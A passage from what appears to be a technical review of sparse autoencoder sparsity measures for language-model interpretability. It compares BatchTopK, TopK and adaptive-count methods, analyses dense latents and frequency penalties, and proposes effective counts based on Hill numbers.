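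This marker is easy to reconstruct because its activation vector is the same every time. The low count of ten latents therefore partly reflects how often this exact vector occurs. The count is still higher than necessary, since Ayonrinde notes that an ideal SAE would need only one latent for the marker.

Using fewer latents on the marker can explain only a small part of any improvement over TopK. With k = 32 and sequences of 128 tokens, moving all the marker's latents to the other 127 tokens would give each of them 0.25 more latents on average.

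Gao and colleagues found that later tokens were harder to reconstruct, and suggested that they contain more features. The first positions were very easy to reconstruct, even though their vectors were more than ten times as long as the others. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which released SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, reports a similar pattern with special tokens excluded. In SAEs on the residual stream (the main vector that each layer adds to), the reconstruction error rose rapidly from near zero over the first few tokens and then gradually levelled off. In SAEs on MLP layer outputs, it peaked at around the tenth token and then declined slightly.

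*Llama Scope* (2024) measured both L0 and error on documents longer than its training sequences. Its SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B were trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens with a k of 50. On documents of 8,192 tokens, mean L0 was 55 over the last 1,024 tokens, and the error was 12% higher than on the training data. Later tokens may contain more features, but the SAEs had also never trained on positions that late, so unfamiliar inputs could have caused both increases. BatchTopK does not account for such trends. *Priors in Time* shows that BatchTopK's loss implicitly treats the codes of different tokens as independent draws from one distribution.

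Neither Bussmann and colleagues nor Ayonrinde identifies the tokens with the most active latents. The clearest examples of high-count inputs come from Stępień and colleagues' work on images, where a separate network predicts the count.

### How much BatchTopK improves on TopK

Bussmann and colleagues first described their method in a 2024 forum post, *BatchTopK*, based on a single set of training runs, and warned that the improvement might be a fluke. In a later paper, they trained SAEs on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, using a billion tokens for each. At 32 active latents, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error than TopK on both models and degraded the models' predictions less.

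The comparison with JumpReLU was closer. On GPT-2 Small, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error and preserved the model's predictions better. On Gemma 2 2B, it always had lower reconstruction error but preserved the model's predictions better only at k = 16. Bussmann and colleagues did not test whether people found the latents equally interpretable.

Stępień and colleagues later found a much smaller advantage over TopK. These are their results for SAEs with 16,384 latents on Gemma 2 2B:

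| k | TopK, variance explained | BatchTopK, variance explained | BatchTopK, mean L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.828 | 0.831 | 19.5 |
| 40 | 0.857 | 0.857 | 38.3 |
| 80 | 0.882 | 0.882 | 75.6 |
| 160 | 0.904 | 0.904 | 150.6 |
| 320 | 0.927 | 0.928 | 302.3 |

BatchTopK explains the same share of the variance as TopK, or slightly more, with 3% to 6% fewer active latents. On CLIP at k = 140, it explains 0.943 of the variance compared with 0.933 for TopK, but most of this gain comes from using more latents, 152.8 on average. Linear interpolation between the TopK results at k = 140 and k = 180 gives about 0.940 at that L0.

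An experiment by Gao and colleagues also suggests that letting the number of active latents vary between tokens has limited benefit. They trained SAEs with a loss that combines several values of k, then at test time compared a fixed k with a fixed threshold, which lets the number vary. The two gave nearly identical curves of error against L0. For SAEs trained on a single k, the threshold did worse once L0 exceeded that k. None of the SAEs in the experiment were trained with a varying number of active latents, so it doesn't rule out a larger benefit for SAEs that are.

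### Methods that set the count for each input

Ayonrinde treats sparsity as a problem of matching tokens with latents, with a fixed limit on the total number of matches. Mutual Choice keeps the largest pre-activations anywhere in the batch, which is essentially BatchTopK. Feature Choice gives each latent a quota of tokens and keeps the latent's highest pre-activations up to that quota. The number of latents active on a token then depends on how many latents respond strongly to it. On GPT-2 Small, SAEs trained with Mutual Choice preserved the model's predictions better than TopK SAEs at equal sparsity, whether or not they were then fine-tuned with Feature Choice. Both methods require the researcher to choose the mean L0.

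In *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025) try to remove that choice. If the decoder directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, a code has the same length, ‖z‖₂, as the vector it reconstructs, by Pythagoras' theorem. Their top-AFA ("approximate feature activation") function therefore keeps the largest activations until the code is about as long as the input. For example, suppose the input has length 7 and the activations are 6, 3, 2 and 1. Keeping one gives a code of length 6, keeping two gives 6.7, and keeping three gives exactly 7, so the function keeps three. Unlike a fixed threshold, this rule keeps the same number of activations if the input and all its activations double.

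Real decoder directions are not at right angles, so matching the lengths of code and input is a heuristic in practice. Lee and colleagues prove that the squared lengths differ by at most a fraction ε(D − 1) of the code's squared length, where D is the number of latents and ε is the largest cosine similarity between two directions. For the 12,288 latents they used on GPT-2 Small, the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.00008. Their formula for how nearly perpendicular that many directions can be gives an ε of about 0.5, and they report that existing SAEs often exceed this. One step of their proof allows a tighter bound with L0 in place of D, but at an L0 of 32 it still requires cosine similarities below 0.032 among the active latents.

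Top-AFA nevertheless reconstructed better than TopK and BatchTopK on two of the three GPT-2 layers tested. The gain depended on an extra loss term that penalises differences between the two lengths. Top-AFA did worse than TopK when this term's coefficient was anything other than 1/32. The method therefore removes the need to tune k but adds a coefficient that needs tuning.

Yao and colleagues set the number of active latents, k, from an estimate of how complex the text is. They had GPT-4.1-mini rate passages from 0 to 10 on criteria such as vocabulary, syntax and conceptual density, then trained a linear probe to predict the rating from the language model's activations. A formula converts the prediction into a k between 20 and 320. They report lower reconstruction error than seven other kinds of SAE at equal sparsity. Their main experiments used only the last token of each passage, so the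 results provide little evidence about how k should vary within a text.

Stępień and colleagues instead train a small network to predict k for each input, with a penalty if the average exceeds a budget. The network can't predict more than twice the target mean, so a dictionary with a target of 50 could never use 170 latents on a token. On Gemma 2 2B at k = 40, their SoftSAE explained 0.846 of the variance with a mean L0 of 36.7, slightly less than TopK and BatchTopK. It also took about 6 hours to train, compared with 2.5.

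*Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) trains an SAE on reconstruction alone and lets training determine the number of active latents. The SAE used an average of 24 latents per image on ImageNet, and the paper then trained new TopK SAEs with k set to 24. Fixing k at 24 keeps the mean but removes the variation between images. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that a correct mean exists, but even if it does, it would not determine how much the number of active latents should vary around it.

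### Real complexity or encoder error

A high count may mean that a token carries many features. It may also mean that the dictionary has no latent for a rare concept and approximates it with several others. In that case, a wider dictionary could lower the count for the same text.

Stępień and colleagues argue that the variation in BatchTopK is "largely incidental", because several strong activations may be redundant or noisy. Their own predicted counts follow visible content. Images with the lowest counts mostly show one object on a plain background, often a bird, while those with the highest contain text or several objects. Simplifying complex images by blurring, cropping or filling in parts of the background lowered the predicted count. Covering parts with black rectangles lowered it less, apparently because the network treated the sharp new edges as information, so even these counts partly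 reflect something other than the number of concepts.

Yao and colleagues' results are harder to use as evidence because they designed the number of active latents to rise with complexity. The lower error suggests that complex passages need more latents, but their SAE also has its own training schedule, which may account for some of the improvement.

Some of the variation in the number of active latents per token is probably noise near the cut-off. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) finds that latents often switch off for a single token and then return. This can happen in a JumpReLU or TopK SAE when an activation hovers near the cut-off, even if the underlying feature is still present.

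Independent flickering of this kind would produce only a small spread, though. If 40 latents are near their thresholds and each has an even chance of being active, the count varies with a standard deviation of about 3. More generally, if all latents fired independently, the variance of the count could not exceed its mean. A dictionary with a mean L0 of 50 would have a standard deviation of at most about 7, far below the 60 of the second dictionary at the start of this section. A larger spread means latents tend to be active on the same tokens. Complex text could cause that, but so could long input vectors or gaps in the dictionary.

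To separate these explanations, one could train several SAEs from different random starting points and compare their counts on the same tokens. Averaging the counts should remove most of the noise from any particular encoder. Scaling all inputs to the same length, as Ayonrinde did, would remove the effect of length, and repeating the comparison at several widths would show how much the counts depend on the dictionary.

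### What to report alongside the mean

The mean is the right measure of total reading effort. Reading every active latent on 1,000 typical tokens would take about 50,000 lookups with either of the dictionaries in the opening example. For someone inspecting a single token, the median better reflects the usual effort, and the 90th percentile shows how much effort a difficult token might take. The median should not replace the mean, because a dictionary with 20 active latents on 80% of tokens and 1,000 on the rest would also have a median of 20.

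A histogram can show what these numbers don't, such as the separate peak for the beginning-of-sequence marker. All of these summaries use counts that researchers already compute for the mean. He and colleagues point out that JumpReLU lets the count vary between tokens, but they report sparsity only as an average.

Papers also need to report how they treat special tokens. *Llama Scope* excludes the markers at the beginning and end of texts from training, while Bussmann and colleagues' histogram includes the beginning-of-sequence marker. This choice can affect mean L0 if an SAE activates far more latents on such a marker than on other tokens. If one token in every 128 had 1,000 active latents and the others had 50, mean L0 would be 57.4, while the median would still be 50.

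Reporting reconstruction error separately for tokens with low, medium and high counts of active latents would also help. Two SAEs with the same mean L0 and average error may reconstruct different tokens poorly, and a difficult token may still be reconstructed poorly when many latents are active.

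## Latents that fire often

Mean L0 also contains no information about how evenly a dictionary uses its latents. It is only the sum of their firing frequencies fᵢ:

mean L0 = f₁ + f₂ + … + f_D

Two dictionaries can therefore have the same mean L0 and very different frequencies, as in this example:

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 5,000 that fire on 1% of tokens | 100 that fire on 45% and 5,000 that fire on 0.1% |
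| Mean L0 | 50 | 45 + 5 = 50 |
| Share of activations from dense latents | 0% | 90% |
| Different latents active at least once in 100 tokens | about 3,170 | about 576 |

The last row assumes that each latent fires independently from one token to the next. If the latents also fire independently of each other, the standard deviation of L0 across tokens is about 7 in P and 5 in Q, so a histogram of L0 per token would barely distinguish the two.

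A person who looks up every active latent makes 50 lookups per token with either dictionary. But a person who remembers the descriptions soon knows Q's 100 dense latents, and then has only about five others to look up for each new token. Q is then much less work to read than P, if its dense latents have meanings a person can learn. If they don't, 90% of the activations on a typical token are unreadable and Q is nearly useless, even though its L0 is the same in both cases.

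### Population and lifetime sparsity

Neuroscientists distinguish sparsity across cells from sparsity across stimuli. Suppose a researcher records many neurons in an animal's visual cortex while showing it many pictures. Population sparseness is high for a picture if few neurons respond to it, while a neuron's lifetime sparseness is high if it responds to few pictures. If the same few neurons responded to every picture, population sparseness would be high, but those neurons would have very low lifetime sparseness, and the researcher could learn nothing about the picture from the fact that they fired.

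L0 measures population sparsity, and a latent's firing frequency measures lifetime sparsity. Their averages determine each other because the proportion of empty cells in the grid of tokens and latents is the same whether one counts by row or by column. That proportion is 99% for both P and Q. Only the spread can differ, so L0 can be similar across tokens while firing frequency varies widely across latents.

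TopK fixes population sparsity, the number of latents that fire on each input, but not lifetime sparsity, how often each latent fires across inputs. Some older sparse autoencoders did the reverse, using a penalty that pushes each unit's average output over many inputs towards 0.05. Ayonrinde's Feature Choice also controls lifetime sparsity, by giving every latent a quota of tokens.

Inequality indices can summarise how evenly a dictionary's latents fire. Chaudhry and colleagues include the Gini coefficient and entropy among their statistics for this. The Gini coefficient of the firing frequencies is 0 for P, whose latents all fire equally often, and 0.88 for Q. A high value is usually a warning sign because it means that a few latents account for most of the firing, whereas a high Gini within a single code means that the code is concentrated. Dead latents distort the Gini of firing frequencies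 too. Adding 5,000 of them to P would raise its score from 0 to 0.5.

The Hoyer measure can instead score one latent over many tokens. Work on bilinear autoencoders, whose latents are quadratic functions of the input, uses a Hoyer penalty over samples. If a latent fires with equal strength on a fraction f of a large sample, its score is close to 1 − √f. Each latent in P therefore scores 0.90, while in Q the dense latents score 0.33 and the rare ones 0.97. Q's average is 0.96, higher than P's, because its 5,000 rare latents outnumber its 100 dense ones. An average over latents can thus hide the latents that produce most of the activity.

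### How much of L0 comes from dense latents

Dense latents are usually reported as a percentage of the dictionary, which has the same problem. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that under 0.06% of latents were dense, which is up to 78 latents in a dictionary of 131,072. Seventy-eight dense latents would add at least 7.8 to mean L0, or 35 if they fired as often as Q's. All the SAEs in that comparison had a mean L0 below 100.

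The 10% convention also affects which kind of SAE looks worse. Gated SAEs had the fewest latents that fired more than 10% of the time, but when Rajamanoharan and colleagues lowered the threshold to 1%, Gated SAEs had about as many as JumpReLU SAEs, and considerably more at high L0.

*Llama Scope* aimed to keep dense latents, those that fire on more than 10% of tokens, below 2% of the dictionary. Its SAEs could not have exceeded this limit. With k = 50, the firing frequencies add up to at most 50, so fewer than 500 latents can be dense. In the smaller of the paper's two dictionary sizes, 500 is about 1.5% of the 32,768 latents. The paper also reports that firing frequencies tend to be lower in wider SAEs, which is expected because more latents share the same total.

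Gao and colleagues used a more relevant measure to detect a failure in which an SAE learns the k directions that explain the most variance and uses them on nearly every token, much like principal component analysis. This becomes a competitive way to reduce the error as k approaches n, the number of entries in the activation vector. They averaged the firing frequencies of the n densest latents and divided by L0. Multiplying the result by n gives the share of L0 that comes from these latents. For a vector with 768 entries, as in GPT-2 Small, the share would be 15% in P and 91% in Q.

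On GPT-2 Small, many dense latents began to appear around k = 256, and the effect was strong at k = 512. At k = 512, a wider dictionary no longer reduced the error much, and removing a latent no longer affected only a few of the model's predictions. Gao and colleagues also found these latents noticeably less interpretable, though only anecdotally. An L0 of 512 is some sign of the problem, because it is large for a vector with 768 entries. Most published SAEs have an L0 between 20 and 150, and a value in that range doesn't indicate whether many latents are dense.

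### A penalty on frequency squared

An L0 penalty gives training no reason to prefer P to Q, so dense latents will form whenever they lower the reconstruction error. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to prevent this by adding a term that is quadratic in the firing frequencies. Up to constant factors, the penalty they describe is

λ Σᵢ (fᵢ + fᵢ²/f₀)

where training estimates each fᵢ from the current batch. The first part is the ordinary L0 penalty. The frequency scale f₀ determines where the second part takes over: latents that fire much less often than f₀ pay roughly in proportion to their frequency, and latents that fire much more often pay roughly in proportion to its square. With λ = 1, the two dictionaries score as follows:

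| | L0 penalty alone | f₀ = 1 | f₀ = 0.1 | f₀ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50 | 50.5 | 55 | 100 |
| Q | 50 | 70.3 | 252.6 | 2,075.5 |

In a JumpReLU SAE, the penalty for a borderline activation is λ under a plain L0 penalty, and the quadratic term raises it to λ(1 + 2fᵢ/f₀). With f₀ = 0.1, the penalty is still about λ for a latent that fires on 0.1% of tokens, but it is 1.2λ for one that fires on 1% and 10λ for one that fires on 45%. Training therefore removes a dense latent's less useful activations, which lowers its frequency and the penalty for each borderline activation.

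Smith and colleagues considered penalising only the squared frequencies, which would have removed the need to choose f₀. The penalty for a borderline activation would then be proportional to the latent's frequency, so rare latents would barely be penalised. They explain that this removes latents at both ends of the distribution and bunches the rest around the mean. Few people would want that in a dictionary for language, where commas are far more common than references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Keeping the linear term leaves the lower end of the distribution mostly unchanged.

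They tested the penalty on SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained from scratch on instruction-tuning data at layer 20 of the chat model Gemma 2 9B IT. At a fixed L0, reconstruction error was slightly higher than with a plain L0 penalty, but still compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs. The dense latents largely disappeared, and the rest of the frequency distribution kept its shape. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced JumpReLU in 2024, they suggested that it might lose its advantage over Gated SAEs if dense latents were removed. In this experiment, it kept most of that advantage.

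### Weighting interpretability by frequency

To find out whether the new dictionaries were easier to understand, Smith and colleagues also had to change how they averaged interpretability scores. The usual method is a plain average over latents, so a dense latent counts no more than one that fires once in a million tokens. In their extreme example, a few latents reconstruct the whole activation vector and all the others detect specific pairs of words. The plain average would be excellent, even though the latents doing the reconstruction might be unintelligible.

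Their alternative weights each latent's score sᵢ by its firing frequency:

frequency-weighted score = Σᵢ fᵢsᵢ / Σᵢ fᵢ

The denominator is mean L0. The result is the expected score of an activation picked at random from the text, which is what a person meets when opening the dictionary at some token. Suppose that every latent in P scores 0.7, while Q's dense latents score 0.2 and its rare ones 0.8:

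| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Frequency-weighted average | 0.70 | 0.26 |

In the experiment, plain average scores showed no clear pattern, though Gated and TopK SAEs scored slightly better. The frequency-weighted scores showed a clearer one, falling as L0 rose for nearly every kind of SAE. For JumpReLU SAEs with the new penalty, however, they began to rise again at high L0, which Smith and colleagues could not explain. These SAEs tended to score better than plain JumpReLU SAEs, while Gated SAEs seemed to score best at low L0. Within each SAE, latents that fired more often tended to be less interpretable, although some frequent latents under the new penalty still scored well.

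The scoring method may be harder on dense latents than on rare ones. A language model reads an explanation and estimates the latent's peak activation in each of several passages, some of which should not activate it at all. If a latent fired independently on 45% of tokens, only about six in a million passages of 20 tokens would contain no activation. For such a latent, the model has to judge how strong each peak is, which is more difficult than recognising whether a topic is present. A low score might therefore partly reflect a poor match between the test and the latent.

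### The objection that the penalty is ad hoc

A commenter on the post questioned whether the penalty had any principled basis. The commenter suggested that dense latents might be the axes of a space that the model uses all the time, and that these axes could look meaningless individually. Splitting them into rarer latents would then take the dictionary further from the model's real features, even if interpretability scores went up. The commenter also asked why the spread of the frequencies should matter, and pointed out that the standard sparsity loss is at least connected to description length.

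The team replied that something like this was quite plausible, and they had raised the possibility in the post that the penalty was "sweeping the problem under the rug". They offered the idea for others to try and did not claim it was better than ordinary JumpReLU training. They thought an ad hoc training method was less of a problem than an ad hoc definition, because improvised methods have often worked in machine learning when the evaluation measured the right thing. The commenter accepted that argument but doubted that automated interpretability scores measure the right thing.

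Suppose training splits one latent that fires on 45% of tokens into nine that each fire on 5%, no two of which fire on the same token. L0 stays the same, but with f₀ = 0.1 the total penalty falls from 2.48 to 0.68, so training has a strong incentive to split the latent. If the nine parts are as unintelligible as the original, the frequency-weighted score also stays the same, so splitting alone cannot explain an improvement in it. But if the parts are easier to describe because each covers less text, the score rises even when the model uses a single dense feature. The commenter's worry about the scores is therefore justified when dense latents correspond to something real, which is the most important case here.

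Google DeepMind kept a version of the penalty for the SAEs it released later in 2025. McDougall and colleagues combined their L0 target with a second penalty on latents that fire often. An aggressive setting eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens, measured on a sample of about 51 million. They again found that latents that fired more often were less interpretable, but only slightly.

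### Retraining without the dense subspace

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense latents come from the language model or from SAE training. (Rajamanoharan co-wrote both this paper and the post on the quadratic penalty.) They trained a TopK SAE on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, found its dense latents, and removed the subspace they span from the activation vectors. They then trained a new SAE on what was left. If dense latents were a by-product of SAE training, the new SAE should have learned new ones.

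When Sun and colleagues removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents and trained a new SAE on the resulting vectors, it developed hardly any dense latents. As a control, they removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of latents that were not dense, and the SAE trained on those vectors still had many dense latents. The results were the same with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents, which leveled off within about the first 100,000 steps.

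The experiment is good evidence that something in the activations causes dense latents, but it doesn't establish that each one is a feature of the model. The control removed the directions of the same number of latents, but probably much less of the variance. An SAE might use dense latents wherever the vectors vary a lot, whatever that variation means. Another test counts against the simplest version of this explanation, in which dense latents exist only to capture variance. In that case, they should line up with the top principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most. One pair of latents consistently lined up with the first component, but even the top five components together accounted for little of the other dense latents' length.

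*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop paper, found that SAEs trained from different random starting points learned the same dense subspace but different dense latents within it. This is consistent with the subspace being real and the individual directions being partly arbitrary. When latents fire on most tokens, sparsity hardly constrains their directions, because a different set of axes for the same space can reconstruct the vectors equally well. Interpreting such latents one at a time may therefore fail even though the space as a whole has a clear function.

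### Pairs that point in opposite directions

Most dense latents come in pairs whose directions are nearly opposite. Sun and colleagues measure this with an antipodality score. For latent i, it is the highest value, over all other latents j, of

cos(encoderᵢ, encoderⱼ) × cos(decoderᵢ, decoderⱼ)

If both cosines are −0.95, the score is 0.90. Two nearly identical latents would also score highly, but Sun and colleagues found no such duplicates among the high-scoring latents. Most dense latents scored above 0.9, especially those that fired on more than 30% of tokens. The pattern also appeared in GPT-2 Small and in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

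The pairs exist because activations in an SAE can't be negative. A quantity that can be positive or negative, such as a token's position relative to the middle of its sentence, needs one latent for each sign. According to the workshop paper, the two members of a pair never fire together. The 100 dense latents in dictionary Q could instead be 50 pairs, each with one member or the other active on 90% of tokens. Q would then have 50 signed coordinates that are nearly always in use and 5,000 rare latents that are sparse in the usual sense. Allowing negative activations would halve the number of dense latents without changing L0, because each pair contributes at most one to the count on any token.

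Other kinds of dictionary need not have such pairs. Anthropic examined the ten densest latents in a cross-layer transcoder, a dictionary with 30 million latents that predicts the outputs of several layers instead of reconstructing one vector. The two latents with the most nearly opposite meanings, one for tokens that are unlikely to end a sentence and one for possible ends of sentences or clauses, had a cosine similarity of only −0.14. Anthropic found plausible interpretations for six of the ten, many involving punctuation, tokenisation or grammar. Some dense latents survived even in so wide a dictionary, which is surprising because one might expect training to split them into many rarer ones.

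### What dense latents represent

Sun and colleagues then tried to identify what the dense latents do in a set of public JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, each with about 16,000 latents. They used an automated test for each of six classes:

| Class | What it follows | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance stronger than 0.4 in either direction |
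| Meaningful word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75 (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
| Context-binding | The topic currently under discussion | More than 75% of the changes caused by steering go the expected way |
| Nullspace | Directions with almost no direct effect on the next token | More than 0.2 of the encoder's length lies in the ten weakest output directions |
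| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes, or most suppresses, share an initial |
| PCA | The direction of greatest variance | Cosine similarity with that direction above 0.75 |

Position latents are the easiest to accept as dense features, because a model needs information about how far into a sentence each token is, for instance to predict a full stop. Latents that followed the distance from the start of a paragraph were unaffected when Sun and colleagues inserted extra line breaks for formatting, so these latents seem to track real paragraph boundaries. Latents for position in a sentence or paragraph were common before layer 10, and latents for position in the whole text occurred throughout the model.

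The nullspace latents have a less obvious function. A model rescales its final activation vector to a standard size, then multiplies it by a matrix to give every possible next token a score. Some directions in the vector barely affect these scores directly, but extra length along one of them makes the rescaling shrink the rest of the vector. This evens out the scores and makes the prediction less certain. When Sun and colleagues removed the direction of one pair of these latents, the model's predictions became more certain, and the effect was much smaller when they held the rescaling factor fixed. Some other nullspace latents had a negligible effect on certainty, and their function is unknown.

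In the last layer, fewer than 1% of all latents met the nullspace test, but they made up 40% of the dense latents. Another 21, about 20% of the dense latents, were alphabet latents. One of these fired on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affected most began with R. If 21 latents were about 20% of the dense ones, the SAE had about 105 dense latents, which together added at least 10.5 to its mean L0.

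Context-binding latents do not have a fixed meaning. In one document, a pair in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model by removing the pair's directions and adding back one of the two at twice the strength it had reached earlier in the text. For several pairs, this reliably moved the model's continuation towards the matching topic. A language model judged the results for the 11 best pairs. It found 2% to 5% of continuations unclear when it compared them with examples from the same document, and 53% to 80% with examples from other documents. The experiment makes it more likely that these latents mark whichever topic is current, but it can't rule out that they represent general properties that are hard to put into words.

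Sun and colleagues say that they have explained less than half of the dense latents, and that some of the rest may be noisy mixtures of sparse features. Passing one of their tests also doesn't amount to an explanation, as the nullspace latents with no measurable effect show. They still conclude that penalties such as Smith and colleagues' are a mistake if the goal is to find what the model uses, and suggest giving SAEs a separate component for dense subspaces. Given the retraining result, their suggestion seems a better default than removing every latent that fires more than 10% of the time. A penalty remains reasonable when someone mainly wants a dictionary of rare, nameable concepts and is willing to lose some of the information the model uses constantly.

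### Counting dense latents separately

L0 counts dense latents along with those specific to the token, so a mean L0 of 50 doesn't imply that each token activates 50 latents because they are relevant to it. In Q, about 45 of the 50 would come from the same hundred latents whatever the text was about, and only about five would be specific to the token. Q's codes also take fewer bits to transmit than P's, even though their mean L0 is the same.

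Researchers should therefore split mean L0 into the part that comes from dense latents and the rest, which gives 0 + 50 for P and 45 + 5 for Q. The split only requires adding up firing frequencies that most papers already collect, and it is more informative than the percentage of latents that are dense.

Excluding dense latents from L0 entirely would hide some of the work of interpretation. A reader needs to learn what a position latent means only once, but has to work out what a context-binding latent means in each document, and many dense latents have no known meaning. Exclusion would also let training lower L0 by making latents fire more often. With a 10% cut-off, for example, a latent that fires on 9% of tokens adds 0.09 to L0, but one that fires on 11% adds nothing. Reporting the dense share at several cut-offs, such as 1%, 10% and 30%, reduces the dependence on any one of them.

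The split is especially useful for comparing layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the proportion of dense latents was stable from layer 5 to layer 23, then rose in the last two layers, where the alphabet and nullspace latents appear. Two SAEs with the same mean L0, one from the middle of the model and one from the end, could therefore differ considerably in how many token-specific latents a person has to read.

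## Effective counts from entropy and concentration

Even when dense latents are counted separately from rare ones, each active latent still counts as one, however weak it is. An effective count gives weak latents less weight without a cut-off. It is the number of equally strong latents that would make a code as concentrated as the actual one, so a code with an effective count of 2.3 is about as concentrated as one with two or three equally strong latents.

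The idea of an effective count comes from ecology, where the number of species in a forest is a poor summary if one species makes up 99% of the trees. Hill (1973), in *Diversity and evenness*, showed that the number of species, Shannon's entropy and Simpson's index (the chance that two random individuals belong to the same species) all give effective numbers of species, which differ only in how much they discount rarer species.

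### From L0 to the participation ratio

To apply this to a code, divide each activation by the total, so that latent i has the share pᵢ = zᵢ/‖z‖₁. The Hill number of order q, summed over the active latents, is

E_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

At order 0 every active latent adds 1 to the sum, so E₀ is L0. The exponent is undefined at q = 1, but as q approaches 1 the formula approaches the exponential of Shannon entropy:

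E₁ = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

At order 2 the formula becomes

E₂ = 1/Σ pᵢ² = (Σ zᵢ)²/Σ zᵢ²

Physicists and neuroscientists call this the participation ratio, and statisticians call it the effective sample size when the zᵢ are weights on observations. As q goes to infinity, the count approaches 1 divided by the largest share.

| Code | q = 0 (L0) | q = ½ | q = 1 | q = 2 | q → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
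| A: 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| B: 13, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 2.73 | 1.99 | 1.49 | 1.23 |
| C: 10, 5.5, and five at 0.1 | 7 | 3.14 | 2.27 | 1.96 | 1.60 |

Two columns restate earlier measures. The count at q = ½ is the Lp quasi-norm at p = ½ divided by the L1 norm. The count at q = 2 is the square of the ratio ‖z‖₁/‖z‖₂ in the Hoyer measure, so this count and the Hoyer measure always rank codes from the same dictionary in the same order of sparsity.

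The effective count is 1 divided by the average share of activation per latent, with each latent weighted by its own share. The average is harmonic at q = 0, geometric at q = 1 and arithmetic at q = 2. In code B, the strong latent has a share of 0.8125 and the other three have 0.0625 each. The arithmetic average is 0.8125² + 3 × 0.0625² = 0.672, which gives a count of 1.49. The geometric average is 0.502, which gives a count of 1.99.

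Code A is now the least sparse. Its four latents are equally strong, so its effective count is 4 at every order. The effective count of an uneven code falls as q rises. The five weak latents in C add 5 to L0, but only 0.35 to the count at order 1 and 0.12 at order 2. C's count drops below A's at about q = 0.32, the same crossing point as for the Lp penalties.

A very long tail of weak latents can still dominate the count at order 1. Suppose code A also had 16,000 latents at 0.001 each, together holding half of the total activation. L0 would be 16,004, the count at order 1 would be 506, and the count at order 2 would be 16.

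Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, use a simpler per-token count, the number of latents needed to cover 75% or 95% of the activation. At 75%, the counts are 3 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. At 95%, they are 4, 4 and 2. B needs a fourth latent because its three strongest cover only 93.75%. These counts again depend on a chosen cut-off, this time a percentage. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses "effective L0" for the ordinary count of non-zero entries, so a measure's name doesn't reliably show what it counts.

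Effective counts also avoid the problems that inequality indices have with dictionary width. Dead latents have a share of zero, so they don't change the count. Effective counts violate Cloning, as a measure of reading effort should. Jost explains in *Entropy and diversity* that splitting every species into two equal groups doubles the effective number at every order.

### One token or a whole dataset

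An effective count computed from the shares within one token's code approximates how many latents matter on that token. Computed from each latent's share of the activation summed over all tokens in a dataset, it is the number of latents that the dictionary effectively uses across the text.

The two dictionaries from the discussion of dense latents illustrate the difference. Both have a mean L0 of 50, but P has 5,000 latents that each fire on 1% of tokens, while Q has 100 that fire on 45% and 5,000 that fire on 0.1%. If all activations are equally strong, the counts are:

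| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Mean effective count per token, any order | 50 | 50 |
| Dataset count, order 0 | 5,000 | 5,100 |
| Dataset count, order 1 | 5,000 | 205 |
| Dataset count, order 2 | 5,000 | 123 |

P and Q have the same per-token count and the same number of latents that ever fire. Their dataset counts at orders 1 and 2 differ because most of Q's activation comes from its 100 dense latents.

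In Jost's account of ecological diversity, the average diversity within sites times the diversity between sites equals the diversity of the whole region. For a dictionary, tokens take the place of sites, so dividing the dataset count by the typical per-token count gives the diversity between tokens, which is about 100 for P and 4 for Q. This means P's tokens are as varied as 100 tokens that share no latents, and Q's are as varied as four such tokens.

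This rule requires averaging the tokens' entropies before taking the exponential. Suppose that two tokens have the same total activation, one from a single latent and the other from 100 equally strong latents that the first doesn't use. Their effective counts are 1 and 100, with a mean of 50.5, but the count for the pooled data is only 20. Averaging the entropies first gives 10, and 10 × 2 = 20, as the rule requires. The ordinary mean of 50.5 is still the right one to compare with mean L0, because it describes the average amount of reading. A paper therefore needs to state which average it uses.

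Raw entropies are also easy to misread. A community of eight equally common species has an entropy of 3 bits and a community of sixteen has 4 bits, but Jost points out that the second is twice as diverse. Chaudhry and colleagues report entropy divided by its maximum, log D, for dictionaries of 4,096 latents with an L0 of about 128. This ratio was 0.755 for TopK and 0.899 for their adaptive elastic net. The corresponding effective counts are about 530 and 1,770 latents, which differ by a factor of about three.

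Those shares are based on how often each latent fires, not how strongly. Chaudhry and colleagues also track an effective sample size, which is the order 2 count computed from each latent's average activation. A latent that fires rarely but strongly has a larger share when shares are based on average activation, so the two counts can differ because of their shares as well as their order.

Summing activations over a dataset also gives more weight to tokens with large total activations. These could include the first few tokens of a text, whose vectors are unusually long. Computing the shares within each token and then averaging them would give every token the same weight.

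### What a share should measure

The choice of share can matter as much as the choice of q. These are the order 1 counts for the three codes with two kinds of share:

| Code | Shares of activation | Shares of squared activation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| B | 1.99 | 1.11 |
| C | 2.27 | 1.73 |

Squaring the activations gives strong latents more weight. When the decoder directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, each latent's share of the total squared activation is its share of the reconstruction error that the latents prevent.

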